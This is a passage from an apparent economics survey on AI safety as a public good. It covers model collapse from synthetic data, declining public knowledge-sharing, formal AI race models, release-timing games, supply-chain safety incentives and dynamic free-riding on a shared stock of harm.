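How bad this gets depends on whether the developer keeps its old data. Suppose it fits a simple statistical model, generates as much data as it started with, and fits the model again. If the new data replaces the old, every round adds the same amount of squared error, so the total after ten rounds is ten times that after the first. If the developer keeps everything, the data from round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the pool and adds only 1/*i*² as much squared error as the first round. The total therefore never exceeds 1 + 1/4 +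 1/9 + … = π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first round's error. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, cite work that extends this bound to all models. They also concluded from the published training details of the Llama, GPT and Phi models that developers do reuse old data and add new material from the web. *Position* (2025) adds that the leading laboratories already hold plenty of human text from before AI-generated pages became common.

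*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a less reassuring result, a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grows. This conflicts with the bound less than it seems to, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) finds that training stays stable if the ratio of human to synthetic data is above a threshold. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that synthetic data in the right mixture can even bring large gains in a single round of training, although textbook-style synthetic text produced some of the patterns of collapse.

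Vu and colleagues come closest to describing a harm that developers share, because the companies in their study all train on a common pool of one another's output. Suppose four equal companies each take half of their new training data from this pool. One company's own earlier output then makes up an eighth of its next model's new training data. If the company cleaned up that output, it would receive only a quarter of the industry's gain, as in the running model. But in the study's experiments, rivals' output also helped models by supplying material that their own training data lacked, while making them more alike on the tasks they had in common.

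Uniformity could harm users. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues model an AI system that learns from people's beliefs and feeds them back to the public. In their model, specialised systems trained on local or topical data reliably improve what people learn, but replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one subject.

*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) examines how collapse would affect the people who use AI. In its "collaboration game", two partners make something together. In one example, each partner can do a share of the work themselves at a cost of 2, have AI do it at a cost of 1.5, or do nothing. A share done by a human is worth 2.25 to each partner. A share done by AI is worth the same when hardly anyone uses AI, but only 1.25 when everyone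 does.

Without AI, everyone works and ends up with 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. When AI arrives, people switch to it to save 0.5 until half of them use it. AI work is then worth 0.5 less, so switching no longer helps. But anyone whose partner uses AI also gets 0.5 less, which happens half the time, so the average person ends up with 2.25. Baumann and colleagues prove that AI always lowers welfare when people would have done a task without it and collapse is strong enough that some still do it themselves. For tasks that nobody would otherwise do, such as routine transcription, AI raises welfare.

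The size of the loss depends on the assumed rate of collapse. In the game, AI gets worse as more people use it, and developers have no archive of human work to train on. The results on retained data suggest a milder decline for many tasks. If full adoption reduced the value of AI work by only 0.2, everyone would use AI and each person would be better off by 0.1.

### Knowledge that people stop sharing

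An archive doesn't contain answers to questions about software released last month, so AI developers also need people to keep writing. The clearest evidence that people are writing less comes from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer one another's questions. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes a study in which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared the site with similar platforms and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. In the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the number of questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter relative to those comparison groups.

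Kallel and El Louadi caution that programmers may have moved the same reasoning to private chats and company wikis. The public would still lose access to it, but if the conversations go into one company's training data, that company would have as a private asset something that every developer could once use.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model how far such a decline could go. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Studying a case produces both, but people study to decide their own case and ignore the small amount they add to general knowledge, a positive externality. When an AI system gives good advice on individual cases, people study less and so add less to general knowledge. The stock shrinks because existing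 knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.

The decline becomes self-reinforcing if the elasticity of effort is above 4. This elasticity is roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for it falls by 1%. Once very little general knowledge is left, halving the stock reduces the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. It also makes studying less rewarding, because knowledge of a particular case is worth less without general knowledge to interpret it. With an elasticity of 2, people halve their effort, so effort falls by less than the need for it and the stock can recover. With an elasticity of 6, they cut their effort to an eighth, and the stock dwindles towards zero.

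If the elasticity of effort is above 4, a society that starts with enough general knowledge can keep it only until AI advice passes a certain accuracy. Beyond that point, knowledge collapses no matter how much the society started with. Below 4, knowledge doesn't collapse, but more accurate advice still reduces it. Under a mild further assumption, sufficiently accurate AI lowers welfare in both cases, even if less accurate AI raises it. When the elasticity is above 4 and people pool their knowledge on a very large scale, the accuracy that maximizes welfare is more than 80% of the accuracy at which knowledge collapses, so a regulator aiming for it would have little room for error.

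This result makes it unclear whether improving accuracy counts as investing in safety. A company that makes its AI more accurate puts fewer errors on the web, but it also gives people a stronger reason to stop studying. The theoretical model treats AI accuracy as fixed, so developers make no choices in it. They would presumably suffer eventually, because advice on a particular case is worthless to people with no general knowledge.

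Kallel and El Louadi accept that the externality is real but doubt that it leads to collapse. They say that nobody has measured the elasticity, and that liability, licensing and reputation keep doctors and engineers studying. They also point out that AI produces general knowledge, such as the protein structures predicted by AlphaFold. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a fixed flow of machine-made knowledge in an extension of their model. The stock of general knowledge then never reaches zero, but more accurate advice still reduces it. The objection is stronger if AI produces more general knowledge as it improves, since the stock could then grow even while people studied less.

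Kallel and El Louadi's remaining objections are that the model leaves out new kinds of skill, that similar alarms date back to Plato's account of writing and mostly proved false, and that no company has a reason to make its own product less accurate. The last objection counts against limiting accuracy as a remedy, but not against the existence of the harm. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, adds that the model's generations are identical and never overlap, and argues that including overlap would change its stability results.

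A single AI company can also update its model too rarely. In *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI*, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2024) study a company that decides when to retrain a system that competes with a forum. The forum becomes less useful as people leave it, so the company can let its system go out of date without losing many users. In one example with 20 rounds, the company earns most by retraining in seven, while users would do best if it retrained in all 20. These users still gain from AI overall, but Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that in other cases the most profitable schedule leaves users worse off than if AI did not exist. There is only one AI company in this game, so free-riding cannot explain why it retrains too little.

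### Filters and licences

A developer can protect its training data by filtering out AI text, although the tools are imperfect. One detector tested for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* caught only 15% of AI text in languages other than English. Even a perfect filter would not change the pages that readers see, and it would give the developer less reason to care what its model adds to them.

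Paying for human writing can give people a reason to keep producing it. If developers paid the full social value of the writing they used, they would bear the loss from its decline themselves. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi et al., 2026) argues that payments would fall short of that value even with strong copyright and costless bargaining. A dominant AI company can hold prices down and accept lower-quality work in return. It underpays most for original work because it prefers representative data. As models improve, writers also rely on them more, so even newly purchased human text becomes more uniform and makes later models worse.

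Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026), in *From Competition to Collaboration*, study an exchange without payments, because payments might alienate a forum's volunteers. An AI company sends the forum questions that are difficult for its model, and the forum publishes the ones that suit its members. In simulations with real Stack Exchange questions, the company obtained 51–63% of the learning value it could have had if both sides had shared all their information, and the forum obtained 58–70% of the engagement it could have had. Fono and colleagues measured learning value by how unexpected a question was for the model, so they did not test whether the answers would improve the model.

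The game includes only one AI company. If there were several, all could train on the published answers, but only the company that sent the questions would reveal its model's weaknesses. Each would therefore prefer another company to make the bargain.

### How well does a public bad describe it?

Clutter is closest to a shared harm for readers, who cannot easily avoid it when they search the web. Developers can avoid more of it because they have archives, filters and licences.

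Self-protection of this kind could make the under-investment worse. In the running model, four firms each bear 10 of every 100 units of harm and choose 10% of the efficient level of safety, while a cartel chooses 40%. If the firms protect their data and so cut their own losses to 2 each, while outsiders still bear 60, the total harm falls to 68. Each firm then bears about 3% of the harm and provides about 3% of the efficient level of safety. Even a cartel would provide only about 12%. These shares are invented, and none of the models above estimates the real ones, but the direction of the effect does not depend on the exact numbers.

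Developers share a larger stake in the supply of new human writing, because existing archives don't cover software that has yet to be released. Making a model more accurate does not protect that supply and may reduce it. To protect it, developers would have to help sustain public sources, and each would benefit from that help whether or not it contributed. Their stakes are also unequal, since a large company that receives questions directly from its users may need public forums less than its smaller rivals do.

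## Does competition for the lead make safety worse?

In the running model, safety costs a firm only money. When firms compete to be first, safety work also slows a firm relative to its rivals, and that can matter much more than the money.

### The first race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presented the first formal model of an AI race. In it, *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 after any disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival whose AI works,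 and at *e* = 1 this is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same safety level *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s*·*e*, so the team gains *ε*·*s*·*e*/*µ*. It also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases that it would have won anyway, so it loses *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal at *s* = *µ*/(*e*·*n*). If this value exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety.

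With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose *s* = 0.5 and five choose 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. The two teams gain nothing by being less careful, because each still wins half the time. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had chosen complete safety. If *e* falls to 0.5, the risk drops to zero with two teams and 60% with five. At *e* = 0 every team takes full precautions, because the only drawback is falling behind in the race, and no team minds that.

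In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams can either lower or raise the risk of disaster. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. When skill matters much more than corner-cutting (*e* = 0.5, *µ* = 5), going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. When skill matters less (*e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1), the same change raises the risk from 56% to 72%. The model also shows that teams can become more reckless when they know one another's capabilities.

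### How much of the danger comes from the contest?

Real developers face both a contest and a shared harm. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the two. In its model, three laboratories are moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Safety research continues at a fixed rate, so a slower lab has learned more about safety by the time it reaches each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three businesses. If no catastrophe occurs, one lab also wins a prize worth three times the value of an ordinary lab. A year's head start over a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating that rival to the prize by 2.5.

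Delaying by a month reduces a lab's payoff by 0.25% through discounting. If all three labs delayed together, the delay would be worthwhile for them if it lowered the cumulative hazard by 0.25%. A lab deciding alone counts only a third of the hazard that its own research adds, so it would need a reduction of 0.75%. Delaying alone also lowers its chance of winning the prize, which raises the required reduction to about 8.3%.

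The table gives the probability of catastrophe with and without each problem.

| | A head start helps win the prize | The prize goes to a lab at random |
|---|---|---|
| **Each lab counts a third of the hazard it adds** | 75% | 12% |
| **Each lab counts all of the hazard it adds** | 33% | 6% |

The risk is 69 percentage points lower at the bottom right than at the top left. Removing the contest lowers it by 63 points if done first, but by only 27 if done second. The order matters because each problem makes the other worse. A lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard weighs less harm against the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

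These percentages are not estimates for real companies. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half of their computing power into capability research, so the contest's large effect is partly built in. The labs also discount the future at only 3% a year, so they lose little by waiting. Under these assumptions, however, the shared harm alone could not produce a fast race. Without the contest, labs would spend 0.33% of their computing power on capability research and take 55 months instead of 18.

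The risk also depends on how decisive a head start is. Halving the contest's sensitivity to arrival dates lowers the risk from 75% to 49%, and doubling it raises the risk to 81%. The risk rises with the number of labs, from 53% with two to 81% with four. This comparison assumes that the number of labs does not affect the industry's total hazard at a given speed, so the increase comes entirely from the labs' behaviour.

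### More firms and more resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could perform a wide range of mental tasks at or above human level. Each firm chooses how to split scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first but leaves less for safety. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

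An example with the same ingredients and invented numbers shows how this can happen. The probability that a firm's AGI would cause a disaster equals the share of its resources that the firm puts into speed. Building a safe AGI first gives a firm a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives every firm a payoff of -1, whoever causes it. A firm's chance of being first is its share of the industry's spending on speed. Firms discount the future at 10% a year, and if they all put everything into speed, the expected time to AGI would be one year.

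| Firms | Expected years until AGI | Risk of disaster, separate choices | Risk at the industry optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 6.9 | 14% | 14% |
| **2** | 4.5 | 22% | 11% |
| **3** | 4.0 | 25% | 9% |
| **5** | 3.7 | 27% | 6% |

A monopolist is certain to be first, so its only reason to hurry is to get the profits sooner. Each of two equal firms has a 50% chance of losing, and each of five has an 80% chance, so a firm with more rivals has more to gain by speeding up at their expense. But the best speed for the industry as a whole falls as the number of firms grows, because a disaster hurts more of them.

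In the example, three firms is what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the critical market size. Each of the three has a one-third chance of being first, and the winner's AGI is safe 75% of the time, so a firm's expected gain is 0.25, the same as its expected loss from a disaster. Each firm expects to gain from the arrival of AGI if there are fewer than three firms and to lose if there are more, but firms race even when they expect to lose.

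Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a disaster would affect a firm whether or not it was in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win. If one of the five firms in the article's example stopped spending on speed, its discounted expected loss would rise from 0.09 to 0.19, because it would give up its chance of the prize and remain exposed to the risk from the other four. The article suggests this may help explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while investing billions in it.

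When every firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the risk of disaster on arrival falls if there are fewer firms than the critical size and rises if there are more. In the example, suppose each firm starts with enough resources to reach AGI alone in ten years if it spends everything on speed. If every firm's resources grow tenfold, the risk falls from 24% to 21% with two firms, stays at 25% with three, and rises from 27% to 28% with five.

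Two firms expect to gain from AGI, so waiting costs them money and tempts them to hurry. Extra resources shorten the wait, which lets the firms shift some spending to safety. Five firms expect to lose from AGI, and they hold back partly to postpone that loss. When resources are plentiful, AGI will come soon anyway, so holding back gains them less.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, found a different condition for identical competitors that depends on the technology. Let *α* and *β* measure how fast safety and performance improve with computing power, and let *θ* measure how much harder a better-performing system is to make safe. If a developer multiplies its computing power by *c* and keeps the same split between safety and performance, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by *c*^(*α* − *θβ*). With *α* and *β* both equal to 0.5, four times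 the computing power improves the odds by 41% if *θ* is 0.5 and worsens them by 29% if *θ* is 1.5. Cheaper computing therefore makes the race safer only if *θ* is below *α*/*β*, so knowing the number of firms is not enough to predict its effect.

### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else

Firms also compete over when to release a product whose safety they do not yet know. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI system now or test it privately and decide a period later. In the cases below, a safe system earns a monopolist 1 per period. An unsafe system costs the monopolist 1 in liability, and the firm then withdraws it. Firms that release at the same time split the gains and losses equally. If one firm releases first and its system proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market when the other firm enters.

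Suppose the two systems are either both unsafe, which has a 55% chance, or both safe. Suppose also that private tests always find the fault and that a successful first mover keeps 90% of the market. Firm A's expected profit is listed first.

| | Firm B releases now | Firm B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A releases now** | 0.175, 0.175 | 0.305, 0.045 |
| **Firm A waits** | 0.045, 0.305 | 0.225, 0.225 |

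If both firms wait, there is a 45% chance that the systems are safe and each firm earns 0.5 in the second period, so each expects 0.225. If both release now, each earns 0.5 in both periods if the systems are safe but loses 0.5 if they are not, so each expects 0.45 − 0.275 = 0.175. Both would do better if both waited, but the result is what Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom. Each firm's best choice is to release now whatever the other does, because a firm that waits while its rival succeeds is left with 10% of the market.

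Suppose that the two systems' risks are independent and everything else stays the same. Each firm expects 0.349 if both wait and 0.299 if both release now. If only one releases now, it expects 0.330 and the other expects 0.268. A firm therefore prefers to wait if its rival waits and to release if its rival releases. Both waiting and both releasing are equilibria, and the second, which is worse for both firms, is a race that Choi and colleagues attribute to fear of missing out. As with the airlines and their baggage, each firm would wait if it were sure that the other would.

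Correlated risks make the race harder to avoid. A head start gains market share only if both systems turn out to be safe, because otherwise there is no safe rival to keep out. Both are safe 45% of the time when the risks are perfectly correlated, compared with 20% when they are independent. Many AI products are built on similar methods and a few underlying models, so their faults may well be correlated.

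Correlation can also have the opposite effect, because one firm's release then reveals whether the other's system is safe. Suppose the chance of a fault is 60%, tests catch three quarters of faults, and the first mover keeps 60% of the market. With perfectly correlated risks, each firm expects a payoff of 0.10 if both release now and 0.069 if both wait. A firm that releases alone expects 0.04, while its rival learns from the result and expects 0.16. Each firm does better by waiting whatever the other does, so neither releases, although both would expect to earn more if both released.

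This is too little deployment by the firms' own standard, but outsiders may prefer it. In this case, society is better off if both firms wait when the damage from an accident would exceed about 1.2 times the total benefit of a safe system per period.

Whether firms release too early or too late depends on the risk and the first-mover advantage. Apart from races driven by fear of missing out, a race to the bottom can occur in this version of the model only if the first mover keeps more than a certain share of the market. That share is 61% when the chance of a fault is 55%, 75% when it is 60%, and 100% when it is two thirds. When the chance of a fault is above about 73%, neither firm releases in the first period, and waiting is also in their joint interest.

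An accident in this model harms only the firms whose systems are in use. If the harm is shared, firms that would otherwise wait can end up racing. Suppose that in the last example each firm also loses a quarter of whatever its rival loses in an accident. Each firm then expects 0.025 if both release now and 0.036 if both wait. If only one releases now, it still expects 0.04, but the firm that waits expects 0.01 instead of 0.16, because waiting no longer protects it from the accident. Releasing now becomes the best choice whatever the other firm does, although both would do better if both waited. This is close to Dziuda's explanation of why firms stay in a race that they expect to leave them worse off.

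### When competition makes products safer

A large first-mover advantage and correlated risks can both push firms towards releasing too early. Competition can instead encourage safety if the firm that causes an accident also bears the loss. Tsoy, whose model of an AI supply chain appeared earlier, gives the example of travel agencies that use a chatbot to serve customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. An agency that prevents such accidents has lower costs, so it can offer better prices and take customers from its rivals. The prospect of taking business from rivals, which also drives the AI races, therefore gives agencies a reason to be safer.

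Suppose that four agencies sell moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and that doubling the data used for safety training halves the cost of avoidable accidents. Half of what an agency gains from extra safety then comes at its rivals' expense, so each agency collects 41% more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit. This is still 6% less than would be best for the agencies and their customers together, before counting any harm that accidents do to customers. If the services were more similar (0.8), the agencies would also collect more than the amount that is best for both groups together.

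Adding competitors can make products less safe even when developers invest more than the industry optimum. Going from two agencies to four lowers each one's safety data by about an eighth, because each sells less and has less to protect, and their chatbots become less safe. The industry optimum falls by 29%, so the agencies exceed it by more than before.

The upstream provider of the language model does not pay for accidents directly. It benefits from safety work only by charging the agencies more, and it has to bargain for that money. If it gets half of the added value, and quadrupling its general-purpose data only doubles the data's value to the agencies, it collects a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. This applies as long as the agencies also do some safety training.

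Making the provider liable for part of the agencies' existing accident costs would not change this, because the provider would raise its fees by the same amount. Liability for harm that nobody in the supply chain pays for now would increase safety investment if most accidents are preventable. If most are not, it would mainly reduce profits and sales, and safety investment would fall with them.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that an accident costs only the agency where it happens. The same profit formula can also be applied to shared accidents. Suppose an accident has the same total cost but hurts all four agencies equally, because customers lose trust in every travel chatbot. Extra safety then lowers an agency's costs no more than its rivals', so the agency wins no customers. It receives only a quarter of the industry's gain, as in the running model, and collects half as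 much safety data as the industry optimum instead of 41% more. Competition stops pushing safety above that optimum once about 57% of the cost of an accident is spread equally over the four agencies.

In the extreme case, a disaster would ruin every firm, whether or not it had released anything. According to *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025), such a loss does not affect a firm's decision about when to deploy, and the firm has a reason to wait only if its private liability exceeds a critical level.

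## What changes when the harm builds up over stages?

In most of the games discussed so far, firms choose their level of safety once. But many harms outlast the choices that caused them. An error that an AI system put on the web last year can still mislead readers this year. Economists treat such a harm as a stock. Careless products add to it, safety work reduces it, and some of it decays by itself. Firms that choose their level of safety several times as this stock changes are playing a multistage game.

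### When every unit does the same damage

Let *h* be the yearly damage from one unit of the stock, and let *d* be the fraction of the stock that decays each year. A unit of safety today makes the stock smaller by 1 next year, by 1 − *d* the year after, by (1 − *d*)² the year after that, and so on. A firm with private share *s* and discount factor *δ* values that unit at

*s*·*h*·[*δ* + *δ*²(1 − *d*) + *δ*³(1 − *d*)² + …] = *s*·*h*·*δ*/(1 − *δ*(1 − *d*))

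With *δ* = 0.9, preventing a unit of harm that never decays is worth 9 times its yearly damage. The multiple falls to 4.7 if a tenth of the harm decays each year, and to 1.6 if half does. Persistence raises the value of safety in the same proportion for the firm and for everyone else. The expression after *s* replaces *b* in the running model, so four firms with a private share of 0.1 still choose 10% of the efficient level, and a cartel still chooses 40%.

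The ratio does change if firms are less patient than society. Suppose firms use a discount factor of 0.9 and the right factor for society is 0.97. If a tenth of the stock decays each year, the firms' 10% falls to about 6%. If nothing decays, it falls to about 3%, because most of the benefit arrives in years that firms discount heavily.

In *A strategic analysis of global warming*, Dutta and Radner (2009) derived the same formula for countries that emit greenhouse gases and illustrated it with 1998 data and published damage estimates for 184 countries. When each country considers only the damage to itself, the world emits 6.18 billion tonnes of carbon a year. The joint optimum is 20% lower at a discount factor of 0.97 and 39% lower at 0.995. To reach the optimum at 0.97, the United States would cut its emissions by 9% and China by 34%. The welfare loss from over-emission is 0.11% at 0.97,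 but rises to 9% at 0.995 if warming is five times as costly as the baseline estimate.

These figures depend on damage being proportional to the stock, so that 20% more greenhouse gas does 20% more damage. Dutta and Radner acknowledge that this assumption rules out catastrophes and feedbacks such as methane escaping from melting permafrost. It also means a country gains nothing by tracking the stock, since cutting a tonne is worth the same to it however large the stock is.

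### When damage grows faster than the stock

Suppose instead that two firms share a stock of harm that starts at 1, and they can reduce it in two stages. After the second stage, each firm suffers damage of *S*²/2, where *S* is the remaining stock, so doubling the stock quadruples the damage. In each stage, an amount *x* of safety costs a firm *x*²/2. There is no discounting, and for now no outsiders suffer.

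One more unit of safety in either stage lowers the final stock by one unit, which saves each firm *S*, and costs the firm that provides it *x*. The final stock depends on how the firms decide:

- **They act jointly.** They count both firms' savings, so each provides *x* = 2*S* in each stage. The four contributions add up to 8*S*, which gives *S* = 1 − 8*S*, or *S* = 1/9.
- **Each commits to a plan at the start.** A firm counts only its own saving and takes the other's plan as fixed, so *x* = *S* in each stage. Then *S* = 1 − 4*S*, or *S* = 1/5.
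- **Each sees the stock after stage one and responds.** Let *R* be the stock that remains. In stage two each firm provides *S*, so *S* = *R* − 2*S* and each provides *R*/3. A firm that does one more unit in stage one therefore expects its rival to do a third of a unit less in stage two. (The firm will also do less itself, but its last unit only just paid for itself, so it gains or loses nothing by that.) The early unit is worth only two thirds of *S*, and each firm provides 2*S*/3 in stage one. Then *S* = 1 − 4*S*/3 − 2*S*, or *S* = 3/13.

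| | Safety per firm, stage one | Safety per firm, stage two | Final stock | Total cost per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Joint choice** | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.0556 |
| **Plans fixed at the start** | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.0600 |
| **Responding to the stock** | 0.154 | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0.0651 |

Free-riding is worse in this game when the firms can see progress and respond to it. One firm's restraint today leaves a smaller problem tomorrow, which gives its rival less reason to work on it. Each firm knows this, so it leaves more of the work for later. Acting separately rather than jointly raises each firm's cost, and the increase is more than twice as large when the firms respond to progress as when they fix their plans in advance.

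The gap widens with more stages. With ten instead of two, the final stock is 0.024 if the firms act jointly, 0.048 if they fix their plans and 0.088 if they respond to the stock in every stage. Damage to outsiders also widens the gap. If outsiders bore 60% of the damage in the two-stage game, on top of what the firms bear, the efficient final stock would be 0.048, less than half of what the firms would leave even if they acted jointly.

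Fershtman and Nitzan (1991), in *Dynamic voluntary provision of public goods*, found the same effect in an endless game where people keep adding to a public good. Free-riding is worse when contributions depend on the total so far, because each contributor can then free-ride on others' future contributions as well as their current ones.

The effect depends on how harm grows with the stock. If each further unit does less harm than the one before, as in Zhang and Zhang's model of AI clutter, reducing the stock makes further reductions more worthwhile. Early safety then encourages the rival to do more. Suppose the stock *S* starts at 6 and the last unit does each firm 1 − *S*/10 of harm. The final stock is 3.33 if the firms fix their plans in advance and 3.04 if they respond to the stock as it changes, so seeing progress helps. This form of free-riding is therefore a concern when people and institutions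 can absorb the shared harm only up to a point, but not when the first units do the most harm, as with clutter.

### Fish that a rival can take

The study of these games began with fishing disputes. In Levhari and Mirman's *The Great Fish War* (1980), two countries fish the same waters, and each sets its catch based on the current stock, which grows back between seasons. *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* (Amir and Nannerup, 2000) compares that behaviour with catches fixed in advance.

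Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the fish left after each season's catch grow back to the square root of their stock, on a scale where unfished waters hold 1. If countries set each season's catch according to the current stock, they catch 71% of the fish each season and the stock settles at 0.29. If each country instead commits at the start to all its future catches, they catch 55% and the stock settles at 0.45, which is the best they could do together.

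The difference can determine whether the fish survive. If the stock would grow by 20% a year without fishing, with no upper limit, it grows by 8% a year when the countries fix their catches and shrinks by about 2% a year when they adjust them to the size of the stock.

Fixed plans are fully efficient in the fishery but not in the two-stage safety game, because fish are a commons and a smaller shared harm is a public good. When a rival's catches are fixed, a country that leaves a fish in the sea can catch that fish and its offspring later, so it receives the full benefit of its restraint. Without fixed plans, the fishery is inefficient only because the rival would respond to that restraint by fishing more. A firm that reduces a shared harm always shares the benefit with its rival, even if the rival's plans never change. Committing to plans would therefore lower the final stock of harm from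 0.231 to 0.200, but not to the efficient level of 0.111.

Amir and Nannerup suggest that a regulator could ask fishing fleets to submit catch plans and hold them to those plans. No fleet would gain by breaking its plan while the others kept theirs, which should make the scheme easier to police than quotas. Amir and Nannerup limit the proposal to cases where the fleets do not also affect one another through prices and where nothing is random.

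They also found that more information can sometimes help. Countries that see only the stock do worst, while those that also remember who caught what can punish overfishing. Cave (1987) showed in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* that this may let them recover some or all of the loss.

### Contributions that nobody can take back

*The Free Rider Problem: A Dynamic Analysis* (Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey, 2012) studies whether it matters if people can undo one another's contributions to a lasting public good. In the model, people divide their income each year between private consumption and the public good, basing their decisions only on the good's current size.

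Suppose there are four people, the discount factor is 0.9, the good hardly decays, and each person's yearly benefit from a stock *g* is ln *g*. One more unit adds 1/*g* to each person's yearly benefit. If that unit lasts forever, its discounted value is 10/*g* to one person and 40/*g* to all four together. A unit costs 1, so the efficient stock is 40, while one person alone would stop at 10.

If people can also withdraw from the stock, a contributor may expect the others to do so. In the worst case that Battaglini and colleagues describe for stocks that approach their final level steadily, the four people withdraw any extra unit the next year and split it equally. The contributor gets one year of benefit and then a quarter of the unit back, worth 0.225 today, so contributing is worthwhile only while 1/*g* is above 0.775, and the stock stops at 1.3. More favorable expectations about the others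 can support any stock up to 10.

If nobody can withdraw contributions, the only possible stock is 10. The others cannot take out a unit once it has been added, and because the good hardly decays, they have no future contributions to cut back. Ten is a quarter of the efficient stock, the same fraction that four firms would reach in a single round if they bore all of the harm. Irreversibility removes the extra loss caused by others' responses, but not the original shortfall. The published version, *Dynamic Free Riding with Irreversible Investments* (2014), confirms that the possible outcomes shrink to one when decay is close to zero.

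Making safety work irreversible would change nothing in the two-stage game above, because neither firm wants to undo any of it. The problem there is that rivals contribute less later, which a ban on withdrawals does not prevent.

Safety work varies in how easily a company can reverse it. A company cannot take back a method it has published, but it can dissolve a safety team or rush its next release after delaying one. Similarly, Battaglini and colleagues treat pollution as naturally reversible because a producer can always switch back to a dirtier technology.

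Their results also weaken the pessimistic conclusion from 1991. They cite Wirl's finding that the equilibrium Fershtman and Nitzan studied, in which contributions fall linearly as the stock rises, is the worst one for welfare. In better equilibria, people contribute more as the stock grows because they expect the others to do the same. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 10% decay, the four people in the example could end up with anywhere from 4% to 78% of the efficient stock, even if withdrawals are possible. Similarly, Dutta and Radner found that when countries' emissions depend on the stock of greenhouse gases in more complicated ways, the stock can settle at a low or a high level, depending on where it starts.

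### Paying in small steps

Firms can also make contributions less risky by dividing them up. Suppose two firms can each put 100 into a joint safety programme, and each unit spent saves each firm 0.6. If both pay in full, each saves 120 for its 100. In a single round neither pays, because each unit costs the payer 1 and saves it only 0.6.

Suppose the two firms instead pay in instalments, each three quarters of the previous one: 25, 18.75, 14.06 and so on. Each firm continues only if the running total shows that the other has paid too. Skipping the first instalment saves a firm 10 but loses it the gain of 15 from the later ones. That gain is worth about 10.4 today at a discount factor of 0.9, so paying is slightly better. The same comparison holds in every later round, because what remains is always three times the current instalment. This works only if each instalment is small enough relative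 to what remains. If each were half of the previous one, the first would be 50, and skipping it would save 20 and lose only 10, even before discounting.

Leslie Marx and Steven Matthews showed in "Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project" (2000) that people who see only the total contributed can come close to completing a project if they are patient, want similar things and have a long time to contribute.

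The threat to stop paying is credible here for the same reason as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the running model, however, a firm would buy some safety for its own benefit whatever its rivals did, so it could credibly threaten only to cut back to that level, not to buy none.

### What uncertainty adds

Gradual contributions can also be a symptom of free-riding. *Game of Variable Contributions to the Common Good under Uncertainty* (Kwon, 2019) models a shared stock that tends to decline but also moves at random. One example is the public's goodwill towards orange juice, which any producer can raise by advertising. A single owner would top up the stock at once whenever it fell below a threshold. Two identical owners instead contribute a little at a time, because each would rather the other did it. Contributing slowly does not protect them from exploitation, unlike contributing in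 instalments, because they respond only to the stock. If the owners differ, the gradual equilibrium breaks down and at least one makes lump-sum contributions, which reduces the loss from free-riding.

*Time Dynamics and Incomplete Information in the Private Provision of Public Goods* models people who are unsure about one another and finds that a finite group contributes late as well as too little.

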